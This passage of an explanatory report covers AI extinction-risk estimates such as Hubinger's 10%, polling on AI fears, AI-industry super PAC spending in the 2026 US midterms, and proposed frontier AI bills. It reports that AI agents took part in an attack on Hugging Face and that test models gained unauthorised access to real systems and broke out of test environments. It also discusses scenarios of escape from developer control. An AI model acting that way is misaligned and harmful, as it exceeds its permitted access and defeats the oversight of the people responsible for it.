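A risk of about 1% a year is slightly higher than the average American's current chance of dying from any cause in a given year. But Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is the same every year, because he considers present models low risk and fears systems that nobody has built yet. The second and third rows are closer to his view, and if either is right, several years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it.

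Other forecasts are far lower. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for testing experts' predictions, is part of it. The systems' estimates of the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people are less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The second figure comes to at most about 0.2% a year, a fifth of Hubinger's minimum, and for a much less extreme event. There is no particular reason to trust these estimates more than Hubinger's, since the systems learned from what people have written and have no record on this question either, but they show that other methods can give answers very different from 10%.

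Even supporters treat the number as rough. Geoffrey Hinton, who has called such figures wild guesses, told BBC Newsnight that 10% within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's phrase may convey about as much as Hubinger's number, though it sounds less scientific.

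### What the number can tell a lawmaker

A lawmaker can learn from a personal probability how worried an informed person is, and can roughly compare that with the person's other worries. A senator could also use it to expose an inconsistency, by asking an executive who gives 10% why the company's plans would look the same at 1%. But the number isn't a measured frequency. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Emily Bender's complaint about whom journalists treat as an expert applies here too.

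Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard risk formula, R = H × E × V, to show what the figure leaves out. H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed people are. Everyone is exposed in this case, but he complains that nobody has defined the hazard more precisely than "AI".

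If the hazard is a superintelligence that people don't control, Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction could mean a 50% chance that such a system appears within the decade and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it does. It could also mean an 11% chance that it appears and a 91% chance that it kills everyone if it does. In the first case, a lawmaker might try to make society harder to destroy, for example by controlling who can order dangerous DNA. In the second, almost the only useful policy would be to stop anyone from building the system.

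Hubinger's estimate also includes a guess about what lawmakers will do. Amodei wrote in November that the size of the risk depends on choices, although people often imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the estimate is partly a forecast of how the Senate itself will act. Separate estimates with and without a particular law would be more useful.

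Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of such probabilities in policy. They argue that a probability deserves trust if it comes from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or a forecaster with proven skill at this kind of question. Insurers have such a record for car crashes, and astronomers have such a theory for asteroids. Extinction by AI has no precedent, there is no tested theory for estimating its likelihood, and being good at forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can forecast events that rare. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is 10% doesn't meet that standard.

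One reply is that forecasters can earn trust by predicting smaller disasters accurately. Harford explains that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also includes questions about losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and use to score the forecasts. This would help only if small AI disasters are a guide to large ones. Seismologists can estimate how often great earthquakes happen from how often small ones do, because the sizes follow a regular pattern. Nobody has found such a pattern for AI, and Hubinger fears a kind of system that has not yet caused even a small accident.

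A better reply is that lawmakers don't need an accurate number, only to know whether the risk is high enough to make a given law worth its cost. If the risk of extinction were 10%, an auditing law that cost $10 billion a year for ten years and removed one hundredth of that risk would save 8 million lives on average, out of 8 billion. If the risk were 0.1%, the law would still save 80,000, at a cost of $1.25 million each, and American regulators routinely accept costs of around $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the law would be worth passing unless the chance of extinction were below about one in 8,000. Two people whose estimates differ a hundredfold could therefore both vote for it, and a senator who votes against it because the estimates are unreliable is in effect assuming that the risk is very low.

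The "one hundredth" is the weak point in that reply, because nobody knows how much an audit would reduce the risk, and some laws might increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power, while Trump fears handing the lead to China. If a law could make extinction more likely, a higher p(doom) makes a mistaken vote more harmful but doesn't help anyone decide how to vote. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that Hubinger's number can't justify a particular law, but wrong if they conclude that a lawmaker can ignore what prompted it. Before voting for a measure as drastic as a ban, a senator should want evidence about its effects more than a better estimate of p(doom).

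### What the public already thought

In October 2025, well before Coxon resigned, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News found that 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Respondents who pick "likely" from a list of options are not giving a probability, and may be expressing a general dislike of AI, so the result doesn't show that the public thinks catastrophe is more probable than Hubinger's 10%.

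The figure can't be compared with most others in circulation. The polls in which around 60% of people worry about losing control of AI measure worry, and someone can worry about an event they think improbable. The Pew poll in which 40% expected AI to be bad for society doesn't mention extinction. A newspaper that compared any two of these could report a rise or fall in fear that came entirely from the wording. An American poll and a later British one can't show a change in opinion either, even when the same company ran both, though repeatedly asking the British public the same question can show a trend in Britain.

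To show a change after September 2026, a pollster would have to ask Americans the Yahoo question again, with the same answer options. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, a difference of less than about four and a half points could easily be due to chance, so 56% would be very weak evidence of a change, while 60% would probably be a real increase. Even a real increase could not be attributed to the thread alone, because the eleven months after the first poll also included the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's mathematical claim and Amodei's essay, and a respondent might have heard of any of them or none.

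The 53% shows that the frightening post did not introduce a calm public to the idea of extinction that month. Most people seem to have found the idea believable already, but they had not treated it as urgent, which fits the flat survey results that the AI Futures Project reported in August.

### Why this warning spread

Earlier warnings came from better-known people. Hinton, a Turing Award winner, left Google in 2023, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and publicly criticised the company. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which implies about 6 million for Leike's. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

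The most obvious difference from 2023 is the summer's security incidents. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* adds that in July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and that Britain's AI Security Institute reported another. Misconfigured test environments had contributed to Anthropic's cases, and the company had deliberately switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards. Readers who had to imagine AI escaping control in 2023 had, by September 2026, seen news reports of agents doing things their developers had not asked for, though none of these incidents shows that AI could kill everyone.

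The incidents can't be the whole explanation, because they had been in the news for weeks without producing anything comparable. Coxon's resignation gave the public a person and a simple act to respond to. He was young and unknown, so few people had an opinion of him, and anyone can understand the sacrifice of giving up shares in a company about to go public. Mills notes that researchers who had resigned over safety before Coxon presumably left after their shares had vested. The most quoted lines of Coxon's thread also avoided jargon, though the rest did not. He wrote about people "gambling with our lives", where other researchers had written about misaligned systems.

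Coxon's former colleagues then agreed with him. Companies usually answer a critical resignation with silence or a polite denial, which leaves reporters with one person's word against another's. This time Hubinger, a senior employee still at the company, confirmed the complaint and gave journalists a number for the headline. Harford wonders whether the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" in Hubinger's post helped. It may have, though the number probably helped more. Leike's case was different, because nobody of similar rank at OpenAI publicly supported him with a figure for the risk of extinction.

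Timing and preparation also helped the story spread. Pachocki's essay and the Navier–Stokes claim had made AI the main topic that week, Kokotajlo was saying much the same thing on Joe Rogan's podcast, and the Wall Street Journal had its article ready. The expected share sales gave financial reporters a reason to cover the story, and gave critics who see such warnings as a sales pitch a reason to share it.

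One case can't show how much each of these contributed. Still, advocates had organised launches before, respected scientists had resigned before, and the companies had disclosed the summer's incidents before Coxon posted. This time, the resignation came after the incidents and was confirmed from inside the company within two hours, which was new. If news of a later resignation with a similar launch but no recent incidents spreads as widely, the attack on Hugging Face probably mattered less than it now appears.

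## The 2026 US midterm elections and the bills that followed

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon posted his thread. Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the races, one to keep AI regulation light and the other to make it stricter, and both relied mostly on technology money. Democrats won both houses. By early December, members of Congress had published three detailed proposals that would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

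### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, advocates light federal rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

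Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. It wants stricter federal rules and more freedom for states to write their own. Its committees are Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections. The condition may have little effect, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

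Published totals for the two networks range from $50.7 million to about $117 million, mostly because they count different things. Bloomberg's figures come from a report carried by NDTV Profit, and CNBC's come from a UA.News summary, *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

| Count | What it covers | Leading the Future | Public First and allies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Spending on the midterms; Public First's figure is its own | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | About $117 million |
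| CNBC | Filings on federal candidates up to 20 October | $34 million | $39 million | $78.5 million |
| Tech Influence Watch | 68 House and Senate seats | Not split | Not split | $79 million |
| The Intercept | Primaries only | Not split | Not split | $50.7 million |

The Intercept's figure is the lowest because it leaves out the general election. CNBC's figure for the primaries alone was higher, at $58.1 million, perhaps because it included groups outside the two networks. CNBC and Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, both counted money spent for or against candidates for Congress, and their totals nearly agree. The amounts that UA.News lists for CNBC add up to only $73 million, which is $5.5 million short of CNBC's $78.5 million total. The primaries made up 74% of the total, according to the summary, and $58.1 million is 74% of $78.5 million, so the missing money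 must have been spent outside the primaries.

Bloomberg's total is about $38 million higher than CNBC's or White's. Part of the difference is the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida, which a count of congressional races omits. The rest may include staff, polling and advertising that named no candidate. Public First supplied its own figure, and it has a reason to count generously because it wants politicians to take it seriously. Even the highest total is small compared with the $445 million that Bloomberg says Elon Musk put into the election.

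### How Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and by Bloomberg's count 41 of them won, with two races still undecided. Public First supported 17 candidates, of whom 10 won.

Leading the Future's record looks better largely because it supported many candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge compared spending records with independent ratings of the races and found that, by late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. A success rate of 85% can hide a poor record in the races where money might have made a difference. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 48 candidates were in safe seats and all of them won, only one of the other eight would have won.

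Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election, but its candidate, the Republican Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham according to Stan, or just over $4.1 million according to Bloomberg. South Carolina usually votes heavily Republican, so the network may have thought it was supporting another safe candidate.

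In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First's Republicans did badly too, so the party's bad year probably explains more of these defeats than AI does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

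Backing a likely winner can still be worthwhile, because a grateful member of Congress may take the donor's calls. But several of the winners Leading the Future backed have not adopted its views. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida, supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

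### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, which a count of winning candidates leaves out. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier AI. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent between $8.1 million and $8.3 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for this race, or 42% of what the networks spent on all the primaries.

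Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%. If two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, they would have tied, so the $8 million of advertising against Bores could have decided the result. But Bores had nearly twice as much outside money on his side, and some Democrats may have disliked seeing a candidate get so much help from a network with ties to an AI company. To separate these effects, a researcher would need polls of the district from before and after each wave of advertising.

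Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose laws regulating AI, so the result was not a vote against regulation. But Leading the Future had defeated a legislator who wrote such a law, which may still have shown other state legislators how much trouble an AI bill could bring them. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, had already taken that risk, and both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

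The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, about three times what the network had spent on the race. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

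### What the advertisements said

Federal filings record who paid for an advertisement and which candidate it supported or opposed, but not whether it mentioned AI or what it said about it. No public count by subject appears to exist, so the share of advertisements about extinction, jobs, children, data centres or something unrelated is unknown. A researcher could find out by collecting the advertisements from television and online archives and having two people independently sort each one by subject. The researcher should weight the results by spending, since one advertisement may run thousands of times and another only once.

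None of the four committees has AI in its name, and a voter who saw "Jobs and Democracy" or "American Mission" at the end of an advertisement would have had no reason to think of superintelligence. Many of the candidates Leading the Future supported had little record on AI, which makes it somewhat less likely that their advertisements focused on it.

Andrews and William Lawrence both attacked data centres. Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, made data centres the focus of his campaign and also called for a pause in AI development. Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction in his victory speech in Georgia: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He used the warnings as evidence against the people who issue them. Even a listener who thought the danger absurd could be angry that billionaires were preparing to escape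 it.

### Whether extreme scenarios moved votes

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Politicians are more likely to quote this figure than any other.

The 56% figure can't show how many people voted out of fear of extinction or mass unemployment, because the question asked about AI and data centres together. Someone who feared extinction would have said yes, but so would someone whose electricity bill had doubled or someone who wanted more data centres for the construction jobs. If 50% of voters cared about data centres and another 6% cared only about AI itself, the poll would have shown the same result. Voters had also heard for months about AI agents breaking into computer systems, and could have been worried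 by that without thinking about extinction.

The same poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The figure in the earlier Pew poll was 40%, but Pew also let people answer "equally good and bad" or say they were unsure. Among Pew's respondents who chose either good or bad, 71% chose bad. If NBC offered only two answers, its result doesn't show that opinion had turned further against AI.

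Local ballot measures give better evidence about data centres, because voters decided on them separately. Stan reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Some of them may have wanted to slow AI down, but residents also have plenty of ordinary reasons to refuse a large building that uses a lot of power. In the CNBC survey that UA.News cites, 63% of registered voters said they would oppose an AI data centre within 10 miles of their home.

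The same survey found that 52% wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. But people often hold opinions that don't affect how they vote. Abdul El-Sayed, who used Coxon's thread in his campaign and whose AI plan includes a ban on superintelligence, won his Senate race in Michigan. Mentioning extinction didn't prevent him from winning, but it may not have helped him either, since Democrats who never mentioned it were winning across the country.

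A better exit poll would have asked about electricity prices, jobs, hacking and loss of control in separate questions. Researchers could also have shown groups of voters different messages about the same candidate and compared the share of each group that intended to vote for them. Until someone does this, the most reasonable guess is that concerns about data centres moved more votes than fears of extinction. This would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that people respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

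Fear of extinction could influence Congress even if it changed very few people's votes, because politicians act on what they think voters want. Alex Jacquez, who advised President Biden and now works for the advocacy group Groundwork Collective, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear being on "the wrong side of voters" more than they feared the AI industry's money.

### Three bills with power to block a model

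Members of Congress began writing frontier AI bills months before the election. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills they considered serious as of early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
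|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats (Beyer, Jacobs) and a Republican (Maloy) | A Democrat (Schiff) | A Democrat (Trahan) |
| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December | Announced 3 December | Introduced in July, revised in November |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Government approval before release | Audits and incident reports, but no binding federal standards |
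| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and developers would be liable when their models harmed other people through actions nobody intended. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models improve, or the computing and other resources that go into them. It could also require a set amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it effectively ban fully automated AI research. Amodei had asked in September for embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of progress, and this draft would make versions of both compulsory.

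Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, had Public First's support in the election. Maloy had already introduced a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks, so Public First may have supported her because she agreed with it, though a critic could say that its support led her to sponsor the new bill.

In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that the least it would accept was a federal law with binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three demands, but the FRONTIER Act has no binding standards.

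The third demand had made the most progress. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Sixteen days after the election, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a revision that would override only weaker state laws. Leading the Future's main aim was a national rulebook that replaced state laws, and none of the three bills would now create one. The election probably helped, because Democrats could expect to control both houses, but the bill seems to have lost its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, because of the revision. He has not signed on to the changes.

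### The risks the bills name

American bills often begin with "findings" that explain why a law is needed. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes straight from its title to definitions, so it doesn't open with the developers' warnings or any estimate of extinction risk.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is more modest than the warnings. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by helping with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Extinction would qualify, but as with SB 1047, a legislator need not believe in the risk of extinction to vote for the bill.

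Another definition could still bring the chance of extinction, or p(doom), into a licensed inspector's calculation. The largest developers would have to show that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an inspector thinks a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the benefits would have to outweigh 8,000 expected deaths. If the inspector put the chance at one in a billion, the figure would be eight.

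A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, which it defines to include any system capable of planning and carrying out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A new federal department would write safety rules, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

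The sponsors of the narrower bills mention the warnings when they argue for the bills in public. Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, relies on the warnings most. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that executives and experts were delivering "a clear message" and that he had heard for years about an "existential threat to humankind". Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" when he and his colleagues published the outline of the SAFE AI Act.

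In her office's 2026 press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She didn't mention extinction. Her argument is easier to defend than Schiff's because the incidents have already happened. But a hacking incident alone is a weak reason to limit the growth of a model's abilities. Such limits make most sense to someone who also fears what later models could do.

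The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a smaller proposal, is the bill most clearly linked to a warning. Rep. Whitesides's office says it responds directly to the July letter from employees of AI companies. The bill would have the government track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. This would give officials better information, but it falls well short of the tools for slowing development that the employees wanted.

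A law written in response to an incident can also fail to cover it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order that a system be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the act might not have applied.

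### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic also wrote a bill, and in October Politico published a draft that the company was circulating to lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require safety plans, incident reports and regular outside evaluations. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. The draft would also override some state laws.

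Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. The draft is difficult to reconcile with Amodei's call for a slowdown five weeks earlier. Its safeguard is a slow court procedure, which is a strange choice for someone who fears a hugely destructive attack by AI agents within a year.

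On 30 November Amodei published an outline of possible legislation that was considerably stricter than the October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists government authority to block unsafe models, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Criticism of the October draft may have changed Amodei's mind, or Anthropic may have written that draft to attract Republican votes and saved its real preferences for later. Its lobbying over the next bill will be better evidence of what it wants than either document.

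### What stands in the way

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. With 56 seats, the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 House Republicans. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded campaigners of the 60-vote rule after the election. The rule makes safe-seat donations more useful to his side, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one.

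Some Republicans are willing to discuss AI regulation. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". More than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a caucus on AI safety. But according to the Associated Press, lawmakers still disagree on whether federal rules should override state ones. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

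The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Lieu wants the kill switch approved before then.

The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has set its own deadline, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect writing the administration's current approach into law, so Trump may be stricter in practice than his speeches suggest. But the accord on auditors is voluntary, and a company could hire an auditor by the deadline and still ignore the findings.

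Even the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, might take effect too late to address the warnings that helped produce it. Most of its provisions would begin 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 even if Congress managed to pass it in January 2027. The dangers that Amodei and Coxon described in September could both arrive in 2027. Only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model, which would start almost immediately, would be available in time.
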